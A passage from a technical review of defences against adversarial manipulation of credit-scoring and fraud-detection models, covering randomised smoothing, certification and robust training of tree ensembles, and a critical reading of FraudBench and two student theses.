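Fraud teams may not want a simple majority either. Delattre and colleagues give a version of the formula for any voting threshold τ:

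R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Suppose a card issuer blocks a payment when more than 20% of its noisy copies look fraudulent. With p = 0.9, the radius for a blocked payment rises from 0.32 to 0.53. The issuer would also block more legitimate payments, so a large radius means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it.

### Categories need a different kind of noise

Gaussian noise turns the values in category columns into fractions. The certificate would still be valid, but it would be of little use against someone who changes cards. Switching one category is an L2 change of 1.41, and with σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous noisy copies can't certify the decision against changes larger than 0.95.

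Random replacement suits categories better. In each noisy copy, the firm replaces each category with probability β, drawing the new value at random from all the options. If an attacker has changed d categories, the noise replaces all of them with probability βᵈ, leaving no trace of the attack. The winning share can therefore fall by at most 1 − βᵈ.

With β = 0.75 and p = 0.9, changing one category leaves a winning share of at least 0.65, so the decision is safe. Changing two could leave only 0.46, so the firm cannot certify two changes. But the classifier has to work with records in which three-quarters of the categories are random draws. Delattre and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they certified a safety filter for text and images. Raising the replacement rate from 10% to 50% increased the average number of added text fragments they could certify from 2.3 to 4.0, but reduced the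 share of certified examples from 82% to 59%.

### Changing numbers and categories together

Most loan applications contain both numbers and categories, and separate certificates for the two don't cover changes to both at once. In the examples above, the applicant can change income by 0.32 or switch one category without altering the decision, but doing both might alter it. Once the category change has reduced the guaranteed share to 0.65, the Gaussian formula certifies an income change of only 0.096, or about $5,800.

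Applying the two bounds in turn like this is valid but cautious. Delattre and colleagues derive a tighter joint certificate by working out the worst case for both kinds of noise together. They tested it on a linear model that predicts income from census records. With no categories changed, they could certify correct answers for over 30% of records out to a distance of 1.9, but with two changed, they could certify none beyond 0.75. They describe this experiment as a sanity check, and it is little evidence of how a neural network would do on loan applications.

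The clearest figures for credit data come from a model made of single-split trees. Horváth and colleagues report 74.1% accuracy when nothing changes. Certified accuracy, averaged over the two classes, is 52.7% with one category changed and 29.3% with two.

Adding independent noise to linked fields, such as a loan's amount and its instalment, produces records that break the formula connecting them. The firm can avoid this by adding noise only to the amount and recalculating the instalment for each copy. Smoothing works with any classifier, so the recalculation can count as the classifier's first step. The certificate then covers changes to the amount and the matching changes to the instalment.

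### Certifying only what the applicant can change

Whether a decision can be certified depends on the choice of S(x) as well as the method. Suppose an applicant has z = 0.15. If income and debt ratio can both move by 0.1, the score could fall to −0.05, so the lender can't certify the refusal. If only income can move, the score can't fall below 0.03, so the refusal can be certified. In Ma and colleagues' permitted sets, some fields are free to vary and the others are either fixed or limited to small changes. Their free fields are protected attributes such as gender, but a lender would free the fields an applicant fills in.

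The gain is larger with smoothing. If an attacker can change 100 numeric fields by 0.1 each, the L2 size of the change can reach 1.0, just beyond the limit of 0.95 for σ = 0.25. If the attacker controls only four of those fields, the size is at most 0.2, and a winning share of 79% is enough. The firm can also leave the other 96 fields free of noise, which gives the classifier more information. But the certificate then doesn't cover changes to those fields, such as those caused by credit piggybacking.

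A proof can be needlessly strict if its permitted set includes infeasible records. Suppose a model gives the loan amount a weight of +1.0 and the instalment a weight of −0.8, and that at a fixed rate and term the two scaled values always rise and fall together by equal amounts. If the proof lets each value move separately by up to 0.1, the score can change by up to 0.18, but real applications can change it by only 0.02. The lender would then fail to certify a refusal at z = 0.10, even though no feasible application within the budget could reverse it.

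Proving a result over too large a set is a safe mistake, because the proof also covers every feasible record inside the set. Leaving out changes that an attacker can make is more dangerous. For example, a certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per column doesn't cover a thief who switches to a different type of device.

### Certificates on financial data

Few published studies certify neural networks on credit data, and the main examples concern fairness. They check whether two similar people could get different outcomes, for instance because of their gender. The mathematics is similar to that for certifying a network against evasion, but the permitted changes to the input are different.

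*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding an upper limit on the difference in score between any two people who count as similar. This is harder than checking the alternatives to one application, because the method has to cover every possible pair. The researchers certified networks trained on four datasets, including one of payment defaults and one of German loan applications. The networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 units, and the researchers stopped each calculation after 180 seconds.

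Such a limit can also certify individual decisions. If similar records never differ by more than 0.1 in score, every similar version of an application that scores 0.65 against a threshold of 0.5 will also be refused. The networks in the study were rarely that stable after ordinary training, even without the sensitive fields. At the largest distance tested, 0.25, the certified limit exceeded 0.5, so the researchers could not rule out opposite decisions for similar people. Adding the certificate to the training loss reduced the limit by orders of magnitude, but training took about three hours per network.

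Some networks in other fairness studies are small, and running times vary widely. *Fairify* (2022) checks 25 networks on bank marketing, census and German credit data. It divides the possible inputs into regions and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown" for each. One of its German credit networks has 24 neurons and an accuracy of 70.67%. Since 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, approving everyone would be almost as accurate, and changing an application would never change the decision. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), running times on German credit data range from 10 seconds to 6 hours and 51 minutes.

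None of these studies certifies a fraud detector or a trading model, and none proves that a borrower can't get a bad loan approved by changing entries on the form.

### Do certificates scale to financial records?

Baviskar writes that certified methods often scale poorly to tabular data with many fields and mixed constraints, which limits their use in finance. The preprint gives no source or measurement for this and tests no certified defences.

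Network size is probably not the main obstacle. Baviskar's credit model has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. With 40 input columns, one pass through it takes about 13,400 multiplications. Smoothing with 100,000 copies therefore takes about 1.3 billion, which a modern processor can do in under a second. Delattre and colleagues needed about 156 seconds per example for ordinary image smoothing with only 10,000 copies, but they used a large model that reads both text and images. Interval bounds take even less computation than smoothing. Benussi and colleagues report certificates for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

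The claim is more convincing for fraud models with features based on past payments, because each noisy copy of a payment would need its own totals and averages, which Melo and colleagues found too slow to recalculate exactly during an attack. The number of fields also matters, as the example with 100 fields shows, but much less if the attacker controls only a few.

Mixed constraints are still the hardest to handle. The joint certificate of Delattre and colleagues, published after Baviskar's preprint, covers numbers and categories together, but it has no built-in way to exclude records that break rules between fields. A lender can build a formula, such as the instalment calculation, into the model, but rules that only limit which combinations are valid are harder to include. A proof that ignores these rules may fail because of applications that nobody could submit.

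## What can be proved about a decision-tree model?

A firm can often prove more about the gradient-boosted trees that score many loans and payments than about a neural network. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that practitioners prefer tree models for tabular data, but most work on verifying fairness has focused on neural networks.

Proofs also matter more for tree models, because gradient attacks can't test their robustness. The models' scores change in steps, which leaves no gradient to follow, so the attacks fail whether or not the models are robust. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues treat the results of gradient attacks on XGBoost as a repeat of its scores on unaltered data, not as an estimate of robustness.

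A decision-tree model's score changes in steps, which stops a gradient attack and also makes proofs easier. A tree only compares each field with a fixed list of thresholds, so small changes to a record can produce only a limited number of scores. In principle, the firm can check them all.

### One split per tree

The simplest case is a model whose trees each have a single split. Suppose a lender uses two such trees and refuses the loan if the sum of their outputs is positive.

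| | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is income below 50,000? | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Is the debt ratio above 0.30? | +0.5 | −0.3 |

An applicant with an income of 48,000 and a debt ratio of 0.35 gets a total of 1.1 and is refused. If the applicant can change income by up to 5,000 and the ratio by up to 0.02, income can cross its threshold but the ratio can't. The lowest possible total is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the refusal is certified.

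If the ratio can change by 0.06, it can also cross its threshold. The lowest total is then −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, so the lender can't certify the refusal. The calculation also gives the successful attack, which is to state an income of 50,000 and a ratio of 0.30.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) showed that this method is exact for any number of decision stumps, which are trees with one split. Each stump depends on one field, and an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every field independently, so the worst total is the sum of the worst totals for each field.

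Trees that use the same field have to be checked together. Suppose the lender adds a third tree, which gives +0.4 if income is above 49,000 and −0.4 otherwise. The two income trees total 0.2 for incomes up to 49,000, 1.0 between 49,000 and 50,000, and 0.2 from 50,000 up, so they contribute at least 0.2 whatever income the applicant states. If the ratio can change by only 0.02, the total can't fall below 0.7.

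Sorting the thresholds for each field makes this fast. The time needed grows in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of trees, so this remains practical with a thousand trees.

### Why deeper trees are harder

In a deeper tree, the effect of one field can depend on another. A tree might test the debt ratio only when income is below 50,000, so the lender can no longer find the worst income and the worst ratio separately. The attacker also needs a single record that works on every tree, and a change that lowers one tree's score may raise another's.

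Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof starts from a standard logic puzzle of setting variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. They turn each condition into a small tree. With 13 conditions, for example, each tree gives +1 if its condition holds and −13 if it doesn't, so the total score is 13 if all the conditions hold and at most −1 otherwise. A quick way to find a record with a positive score would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

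This is a worst-case result, and the models that lenders train may be much easier to check. The integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues wrote for the search represents each split by a variable that is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The solver looks for the nearest altered record that meets these conditions:

- The answers for each field agree with one another. An income below 40,000 must also be below 50,000.
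- Each tree ends at exactly one leaf, and that leaf matches the answers to the tree's splits.
- The total of the chosen leaves gives the opposite decision.

If the nearest record that would change the model's decision lies outside the attacker's budget, the original decision is certified. The lender can save time by checking only whether any such record exists within the budget, instead of finding the nearest one.

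The program can also include some of the rules that make neural networks hard to certify. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to require exactly one active column in a one-hot group. At a fixed interest rate and term, a loan's instalment is a constant multiple of the amount, so a linear program should be able to include that rule. The lender can hold immutable fields at their original values, which leaves the solver fewer possibilities to search.

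Running time is the main limitation. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a running time of up to an hour per adversarial example, depending on the size of the model. Kantchelian and colleagues made boosted trees more robust by adding altered digit images in every round of training, over 11 million in total, but the solver had not finished on the new model after a day. The training used attacks that changed a few pixels by any amount, and it made the model easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.

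### Faster but looser bounds

For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein propose a faster check. It finds the lowest leaf value that the attacker could reach in each tree, then adds up those values. If the sum still gives the original decision, the decision is certified. If it doesn't, the decision may still be safe, because reaching the lowest value in each tree may require a different altered record.

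For the lender's three one-split trees, this check adds the lowest values, −0.2, −0.4 and +0.5, to get −0.1, so it fails to certify the refusal. But no applicant can receive both the −0.2 and the −0.4, because the first requires an income of at least 50,000 and the second requires one of at most 49,000. The true minimum is 0.7, so the refusal could have been certified.

The accuracy of the fast bound depends on how the firm trained the model. Andriushchenko and Hein compared the bound with the exact answer on eight datasets, none of them financial. For ordinary boosted trees on a diabetes dataset, attacks within a budget of 0.05 could cause errors on 55.2% of records, while the bound was 61.7%. For trees they had trained to resist attack, the bound was never more than half a percentage point too high, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than the exact method.

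A firm can also make the bound exact by design. If thresholds for the same field in different trees are more than twice the budget apart, no record is close enough to cross two of them, so the attacker can attack each tree separately, as the bound assumes. With a budget of 5,000 on income, the thresholds would need to be more than 10,000 apart, which may be too coarse for an accurate credit model.

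### Choosing splits for the worst case

A robust tree uses the split that best separates good and bad borrowers after an attacker has moved the records near the threshold, whereas an ordinary tree uses the best split for the unaltered training data.

Suppose eight past borrowers stated their incomes. Those who stated 32, 40, 46 and 48 thousand defaulted, and those who stated 52, 58, 65 and 70 thousand repaid. The table shows how many borrowers each split classifies correctly if each income can change by up to 5 thousand in whichever direction causes the most errors.

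| Refuse if income is below | No attack | Income can only rise | Income can rise or fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 55 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 50, which classifies all the original data correctly. But the defaulters at 46 and 48 can then get loans by overstating their income. Robust training sets the threshold at 55, which refuses the good borrower at 52, but none of the defaulters can reach it.

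Real training sets have many more records near each threshold. With 20 records, there are over a million ways to assign them to the two sides of the split. Chen and colleagues therefore go through these records one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the split worse. They report that this usually finds a more damaging assignment than the earlier method in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Vos and Verwer's GROOT method finds the best split under attack and evaluates each candidate split quickly.

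Andriushchenko and Hein instead choose each new tree to reduce an upper bound on the whole model's loss under attack. On their diabetes data, this reduced the error under attack from 55.2% to 35.7% but raised the error on clean records from 22.7% to 27.3%. Adding attacked records to the training data left the error under attack at 46.8%. They argue that training against an attack is a weaker goal than reducing the upper bound, because the attack reveals only some of the errors an attacker could cause and the bound covers all of them.

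### Costs that differ by field and direction

The last column of the borrower table counts the borrower at 58 as a possible loss, because someone could lower that income to 53. No applicant has a reason to do this, but an ordinary L∞ budget allows it. A defence built for that budget can therefore lose accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody would make.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving each field separate limits for increases and decreases:

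xⱼ − lⱼ ≤ xⱼ′ ≤ xⱼ + hⱼ

Here lⱼ is the largest decrease allowed in field j, and hⱼ is the largest increase. An expert rates the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high, and cheaper changes get wider limits. For example, a lender could allow large increases in stated income but no decreases, and no changes to bureau data. The training method uses these limits to determine which records could cross each threshold.

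In a test on malicious links posted on Twitter, the best model raised the cost of a successful attack to 10.6 times the cost against a model trained in the ordinary way. Wider limits usually reduced accuracy and increased false alarms, but didn't always make the model more robust, so a firm would have to try several settings.

TREANT, a method by Calzavara and colleagues, describes the attacker by a list of possible changes, each with a cost, and a budget that limits their combined cost. It works with categories as well as numbers. But Chen and colleagues point out that training is slow because it generally has to consider every combination of changes.

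### What robust trees achieved on credit and fraud data

The most useful comparison for finance is *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025), which tests these methods on German Credit and on a sample of 10,000 IEEE-CIS payments. It measures accuracy under attack with the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, so the results don't depend on whether a particular attack succeeds. The attack budget was 0.06 on German Credit and only 0.000152 on IEEE-CIS.

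The table gives the median accuracy over repeated runs, in percent, and the training time in seconds on one processor core. "Robust forest" uses the method from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, and "Robust Boost" is Andriushchenko and Hein's method for one-split trees.

| Model | German: clean / attacked | Training time | IEEE-CIS: clean / attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
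| Ordinary random forest | 73 / 70 | 0.04 | 77 / 10 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 69 / 66 | 0.22 | 76 / 3 | 2.20 |
| GROOT forest | 70 / 69 | 0.57 | 77 / 76 | 2.51 |
| Robust forest | 74 / 71 | 0.15 | 76 / 73 | 2.20 |
| Robust Boost | 73 / 72 | 15.42 | 78 / 78 | 2,823 |
| TREANT forest | 69 / 66 | 1,443 | out of time | over limit |

The German Credit results are weak evidence about the defences, because most of these models are little or no more accurate than approving everyone, which would be right for 70% of the applicants. The test set has about 200 applicants, so a difference of one percentage point is about two people.

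The IEEE-CIS results look much stronger. A tiny change defeated the ordinary models, while GROOT and Robust Boost lost almost no accuracy under attack and matched the ordinary models on clean payments. Ordinary training probably put many thresholds very close to real payments, and moving them slightly would barely reduce accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein saw a similar effect on images, where most pixels are near 0 or 1. Their robust trees nearly always split between 0.3 and 0.7, while ordinary trees often split right next to the common pixel values.

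But the IEEE-CIS budget is too small to represent much of what a card thief does. If the fields are scaled from 0 to 1 and the largest payment is $30,000, the budget of 0.000152 lets a payment change by less than $5. The researchers also stored each category as a single number, so changing the device would exceed the budget unless the device field had thousands of options. Kireev and colleagues priced a device change at ten cents. The attack could also alter every field, including those the card issuer calculates.

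Two other details make the figures hard to interpret. Gerlach and colleagues chose each budget so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy, but the IEEE-CIS forest in the final comparison lost nearly all of its accuracy, and they don't explain why. They also warn that a model can look robust by giving most records the more common label. Accuracy doesn't show whether that happened here, and the study doesn't report how much fraud each model caught.

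A firm that verifies many versions of a model before choosing one would need to count both training and verification time. Robust Boost took 47 minutes to train on the payment data, compared with 2.5 seconds for GROOT. If Robust Boost's training time grows with the square of the number of records, as Andriushchenko and Hein's worst-case analysis suggests, training on ten times as many payments would take over three days. However, GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while Robust Boost took about a tenth as long to verify as to train.

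### Exact smoothing for one-split trees

With ordinary randomised smoothing, the firm has to estimate the winning share from noisy copies. Horváth and colleagues calculate it exactly for one-split trees. If the noise is independent across fields, so are the fields' contributions, and a short calculation can combine them.

In the original two-tree example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5,000 for income and 0.05 for the debt ratio. The applicant's noisy income is at least 50,000 with probability 0.345, and the noisy ratio is at most 0.30 with probability 0.159. The model accepts only if both happen, which has a probability of about 0.055. The smoothed model therefore refuses with a winning share of 0.945, and the usual formula gives a radius of 1.6 standard deviations of the noise.

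That radius covers the earlier attack, in which the applicant states an income of 50,000 and a ratio of 0.30. The two-tree model accepts this application but would refuse 75% of the application's noisy copies, so the smoothed model refuses it. As with a neural network, the lender would have to use the smoothed model for its actual decisions.

The exact calculation is also quick. Horváth and colleagues certified about 2,000 images of digits in 1.2 seconds, using a model with over 500 one-split trees. This weakens Baviskar's general claim that certified methods scale poorly to financial data, at least for simple tree models. Horváth's method can't handle arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees.

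For categories, they calculate the largest effect each change could have on the score and add up the worst ones. This gives a single certificate covering both numeric and categorical fields. The next table extends their credit results from the previous section to changes in numeric fields. Each entry is certified accuracy averaged over good and bad borrowers, and the columns give the L2 size of the numeric change.

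| Categories changed | No numeric change | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| One | 52.7% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| Two | 29.3% | 26.0% | 23.8% | 16.8% |

A model that approved everyone would score 50% in every cell, because it would be right about every good borrower and wrong about every bad one. The certificates are therefore useful against changes to numbers, but not against an attacker who can also change a category. However, the test lets the attacker change any category, and a lender could get better results by excluding the categories that applicants don't control.

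### From one applicant to all of them

All these certificates apply to one record at a time. No lender can prove that a small alteration would never change the decision for any applicant if its model is useful and has a threshold on a continuous field. If the threshold is 50,000, for example, someone with 49,999 can always cross it. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* makes this point about strict robustness and fairness requirements, and proposes a looser one. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) also aims to measure how sensitive a tree model is.

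Monotonicity is a more limited guarantee that can hold for every applicant. It fixes the direction in which a field may affect the score. For example, it can require that higher income never raises the risk score when the other fields stay the same. Libraries such as XGBoost can enforce this constraint during training by rejecting splits that would violate it.

The lender's third tree adds to the risk score when income rises above 49,000, which could give some applicants a reason to understate their income. The monotonic constraint removes weaknesses like this, because understating income can never lower the risk score. It also ensures that an honest applicant is never refused because of a pay rise, which makes the model's decisions easier to explain.

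But the monotonicity constraint doesn't stop anyone from overstating their income. It guarantees that stating a higher income never raises the risk score, which is what a dishonest applicant wants. The two trees in the original example already satisfy the constraint, since more income or less debt never raises the score, and the applicant could still get the loan by changing both fields.

Monotonicity can block an attack when the easy change is in the direction that raises the score. Chen and colleagues describe malware detectors by Incer and colleagues that never lower their score when a feature increases, because adding harmless code to a malicious program is easier than removing code it needs. A card issuer could similarly require that more payments in 24 hours never lower the fraud score, so that a thief couldn't use that field to hide a large purchase behind several small ones. The same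 rule for income would mean that stating a higher income never lowered the risk score. Combined with the usual constraint that a higher income never raises the score, this would leave income with no effect.

Monotonicity also makes certificates much easier to calculate. If the score moves in a known direction for every field the applicant can change, the worst case is the record with every field moved as far as possible in the applicant's favour. The lender needs to score only that one record, however deep the trees are. For the refused applicant with limits of 5,000 and 0.02, that record has an income of 53,000 and a debt ratio of 0.33, which gives the same 0.3 as before. For unordered categories such as loan purpose, this shortcut doesn't work, and the lender must try each permitted combination.

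## How do the defences compare under the same constraints?

Most of the results so far come from studies that used different data, attacks and measures, so a better score in one of them is weak evidence that a defence is stronger. Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training, clipping and an ensemble on the same four datasets in FraudBench. Adversarial training performed best on the three datasets where rules limited the attack, but only the loan result is clear. The ensemble scores are hard to interpret because it is unclear which attack produced them.

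### The FraudBench results

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of PR-AUC over three random seeds. On the first three datasets, the attack followed protocol C2, which repairs each record and freezes the fields an attacker can't change. The card data (CCFD) has no such rules, so the attack there followed protocol A, which allows any change within the budget.

| | IEEE-CIS (C2) | LCLD (C2) | Sparkov (C2) | CCFD (A) |
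|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.433 ± 0.033 | 0.308 ± 0.003 | 0.626 ± 0.033 | 0.683 ± 0.189 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.412 ± 0.033 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.501 ± 0.033 | 0.598 ± 0.262 |
| Adversarial training | 0.453 ± 0.023 | 0.316 ± 0.004 | 0.577 ± 0.052 | 0.580 ± 0.225 |
| Clipping | 0.367 ± 0.034 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.326 ± 0.013 | 0.572 ± 0.300 |
| Ensemble | 0.030 ± 0.008 | 0.108 ± 0.001 | 0.093 ± 0.015 | 0.794 ± 0.074 |

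### Where adversarial training helped

The loan data (LCLD) left the most room for improvement. When 20% of loans go bad, PR-AUC can't fall much below 0.11, even if a model ranks every bad loan as safer than every good one. The undefended network scored 0.105 under attack, so the attack almost completely reversed its ranking. Adversarial training raised the score to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's score without an attack.

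On IEEE-CIS, the attack lowered PR-AUC by only 0.021 and adversarial training raised it by 0.041, so at least part of the gain probably came from a better model and not from resistance to attack. On Sparkov, adversarial training recovered about 60% of the PR-AUC lost to the attack. Both gains are larger than the standard deviations, but three seeds are too few to be sure of them. Each seed used the same data split for every defence, so comparing the defences within each seed would be more reliable, but the paper doesn't report those differences.

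These scores may be too high because the network trained on examples from CAPGD, the same gradient attack used in the test. This can badly overstate robustness, as it did for the tabular foundation models. Zeng and colleagues leave the stronger CAA and MOEVA attacks to future work. They also don't report how the adversarially trained network ranks unaltered records, so readers can't check whether it scores lower under attack than on clean data, as it should.

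### Why clipping made things worse

Clipping left the loan result unchanged at 0.105 because an attack that moves each field by 0.1 rarely reaches the clipping limit of three standard deviations. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, clipping lowered the score. Extreme values can be useful signs of fraud, and clipping removes some of that information. The network may also have been trained on unclipped records, since the paper describes clipping as a step just before prediction.

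Clipping may have done additional damage if the code also applied it to the 0-or-1 columns that represent categories. According to the paper, clipping applies to numerical values. If it also applied to these columns, it would lower the 1s for every category that appears in less than 10% of records. For a US state that appears in 2% of payments, the limit would be 0.02 + 3 × 0.14 = 0.44, so a 1 in that column would become 0.44. Sparkov, the dataset where clipping did the most harm, has a column for each state.

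### Which attack did the ensemble face?

The other defences in the table all use the same neural network, but the ensemble also includes a logistic regression and an XGBoost model. The paper treats the ensemble as a comparison between models and doesn't name the attack used to produce its scores.

Neither of the two main attacks, CAPGD and Square Attack, fits the ensemble's scores. CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost doesn't have. Square Attack works on any model, but the paper lists it only for protocols A and B, and three of the ensemble's scores are for C2. The scores also differ from the Square Attack results. On IEEE-CIS, for example, the ensemble scored 0.063 under Square Attack with protocol A, compared with 0.030 here.

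CAPGD may have followed the gradients of the logistic regression and the neural network and ignored XGBoost. But 0.030 is worse than the 0.035 expected from a random ranking, and the same kind of attack barely affected the neural network on its own. For this result to be correct, the other two models would have to depend much more on the few fields that a fraudster can change. The code might instead have left out the mask for the ensemble or handled its gradients differently.

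The ensemble scores for IEEE-CIS, LCLD and Sparkov are therefore poor evidence that voting is worse than no defence. The Square Attack results, in which the ensemble never beat its best member, are a safer guide, although that attack could produce impossible records. On the loan data, Square Attack changed 2,836 of the ensemble's decisions, 2,797 of the neural network's and only 290 of XGBoost's. (Part of that gap may reflect how many loans each model refused to begin with.)

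The ensemble probably leads on CCFD because it is a better model for this data, and its lead doesn't show that it resists attack. CAPGD changed none of the neural network's decisions on this dataset, and the ensemble's 0.794 is higher than the neural network's score with no attack. Each test set also has only about ten frauds, so the ranking of one or two payments can change the result considerably.

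### Defences and measures missing from the table

Clipping is the only form of input cleaning in the table, which has no autoencoders, diffusion models or certified defences. The table also has no tree models trained to resist attack, which is a serious gap because so many lenders and card issuers use trees. It doesn't include combined defences either, such as adversarially trained trees with monotonic constraints. *TabularBench* covers seven defences, but only for neural networks.

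Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting five measures together, including clean PR-AUC and the number of feasible flips, but their defence table contains only PR-AUC under attack. A bank can't tell from the table how many disguised frauds each defence would stop, how many honest customers it would inconvenience, or how much money it would save. For future work, they suggest attack budgets based on money and profit.

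### Four defences for card fraud: a master's thesis

Two student theses compare more defences or models, but their tests are weaker. Rathnayake (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Credit Card Fraud Detection Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*, a master's thesis from the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka, used the same public card data as FraudBench. Besides adversarial training, it tested three defences:

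- Defensive distillation trains a second model on the probabilities produced by a first one, which is meant to make its decisions less sensitive to small changes.
- Random noise adds small random changes to a payment before the model scores it.
- Neural Cleanse was designed to find hidden triggers planted by poisoning. The thesis adapts it to flag payments whose scores change sharply when their fields change.

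Besides DeepFool, the attacks were ZOO, which queries the model, and Elastic Net, which is designed to keep changes both few and small. The table gives accuracy in percent and leaves out the support vector machine, which was hardly better than guessing even without an attack.

| Attack and model | No defence | Distillation | Adversarial training | Noise | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
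| ZOO, random forest | 52 | 84 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| ZOO, logistic regression | 7 | 63 | 57 | 55 | 53 |
| ZOO, decision tree | 74 | 77 | 85 | 81 | 83 |
| DeepFool, logistic regression | 6 | 91 | 60 | 94 | 93 |
| Elastic Net, random forest | 56 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 92 |
| Elastic Net, logistic regression | 4 | 48 | 81 | 63 | 60 |
| Elastic Net, decision tree | 58 | 83 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

Each of the four defences comes first at least once. Rathnayake concludes that Neural Cleanse and adversarial training show the most promise and that no method gives full protection. The test is too small to support a ranking. For the random forest under ZOO, the reported accuracy, precision and recall fit a test of exactly 100 payments, and at that size an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of more than 8 points. The figures also imply that distillation was tested on 40 frauds and the other three defences on 50,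 so the defences were not all tested on the same payments.

The 94% result for random noise under DeepFool is also suspicious. DeepFool stops just past the decision threshold, so random noise should move at most about half of the altered payments back to the correct side. The thesis describes adding noise to the ordinary test data, so the noise result may not include an attack.

The results are a poor guide to false alarms in practice, because the thesis used data balanced so that half the payments were frauds. Without an attack, the logistic regression had a precision of 93.7%, and the reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.5% of honest payments. At the real fraud rate of 0.17%, only about 2.5% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent. The thesis doesn't report how the defended models perform on unaltered payments or how long they take to run.

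### Eight models for small loans: a bachelor's thesis

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Microfinance* (Paul, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from BRAC University in Bangladesh, studies credit scoring for small loans. The data consists of 2,000 real records and 80,000 generated by a neural network, so about 98% of it is artificial. The models predict whether the lender approved a loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so a changed prediction isn't always a mistake. The same is true of the loan grades that Sarkar and colleagues studied.

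Eight models were tested against eight attacks. One model, RAT-Tab, is a transformer trained with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, which makes small worst-case changes to the model's weights during training. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network.

| Attack | Ordinary network | RAT-Tab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 81.7% |
| PGD | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| AutoAttack | 59.6% | 68.0% |
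| CAPGD | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| JSMA, which changes a few influential fields | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| COVAC, which makes a few cheap, valid changes | 55.7% | 42.7% |

RAT-Tab did better against PGD and AutoAttack, which can change many fields slightly, but worse against the two attacks that change a few fields, which is closer to what a borrower would do. The abstract nevertheless lists adversarially trained transformers among the most robust models. The two networks have different designs, so the training may not explain all of the difference in their results.

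Paul and colleagues made a fairer comparison by retraining the ordinary network with the same two techniques. The attacker could move each numeric field by 0.03 and switch to other valid categories. Retraining raised accuracy under CAPGD from 69.9% to 76.2% but lowered it on unaltered applications from 89.9% to 80.5%, so it increases overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 60% of all applications. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than on refusing a good applicant might find retraining worthwhile at a lower share, but the thesis doesn't report how many good applicants the retrained network refused.

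The tree models don't show a clear benefit from adversarial training either. Two models with monotonic constraints were attacked with COVAC. An adversarially trained LightGBM model fell from about 90% accuracy to 43%. An Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up simple effects of individual fields and a few pairs of fields, was not adversarially trained and fell from about 89% to 68%. The comparison didn't include a LightGBM model without adversarial training, so the difference could come from the type of model.

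According to the thesis, combining training, calibration, certification and input checks restores accuracy to about 88–91%. The thesis gives no table of results for this combination, and the figure is well above the 76.2% measured for the retrained network.

### Running costs and false alarms

The studies report costs in different ways, but they show when a firm incurs them for each defence. The next table compares adversarial training, the subject of the two theses, with defences from earlier sections.

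| Defence | Extra computation | Effect on unaltered records |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a network | During training: ten extra gradient calculations per update with ten-step PGD | Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 80.5% in the microfinance thesis |
| GROOT forest | During training: 2.5 seconds, against 0.3 for an ordinary forest | No loss of accuracy on the IEEE-CIS sample |
| Vote among five image networks | At every decision: about five times as much | Depends on the networks |
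| Diffusion cleaning | At every decision: 44 noise-removal steps in the intrusion study | Accuracy fell from 86% to 80% |
| Randomised smoothing | At every certified decision: typically 100,000 noisy copies | Usually some loss of accuracy |

Adversarial training suits a payment firm that has to decide in a fraction of a second, because the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one. Training can take a lot of computation, though. Paul and colleagues used about 50 attack steps for each batch, with several restarts, and describe the computation needed as high but don't measure it.

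Testing a defence takes time too. In FraudBench, Square Attack took 7 to 27 times as long on the ensemble as on the neural network. A firm that retrains its fraud model every week would have to repeat such tests each time.

False alarms may cost more than computing, but few studies report them. In the bank-transfer simulations by Paladini and colleagues, adversarial training increased false alarms by 13% to 83%. For a bank that already investigates 10,000 false alarms a day at an assumed $5 each, that increase would add $6,500 to $41,500 to the daily cost. Whether this is worth paying depends on how much adapted fraud the bank faces, which neither FraudBench nor the two theses estimate.

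## Why has the research not produced an agreed defence?

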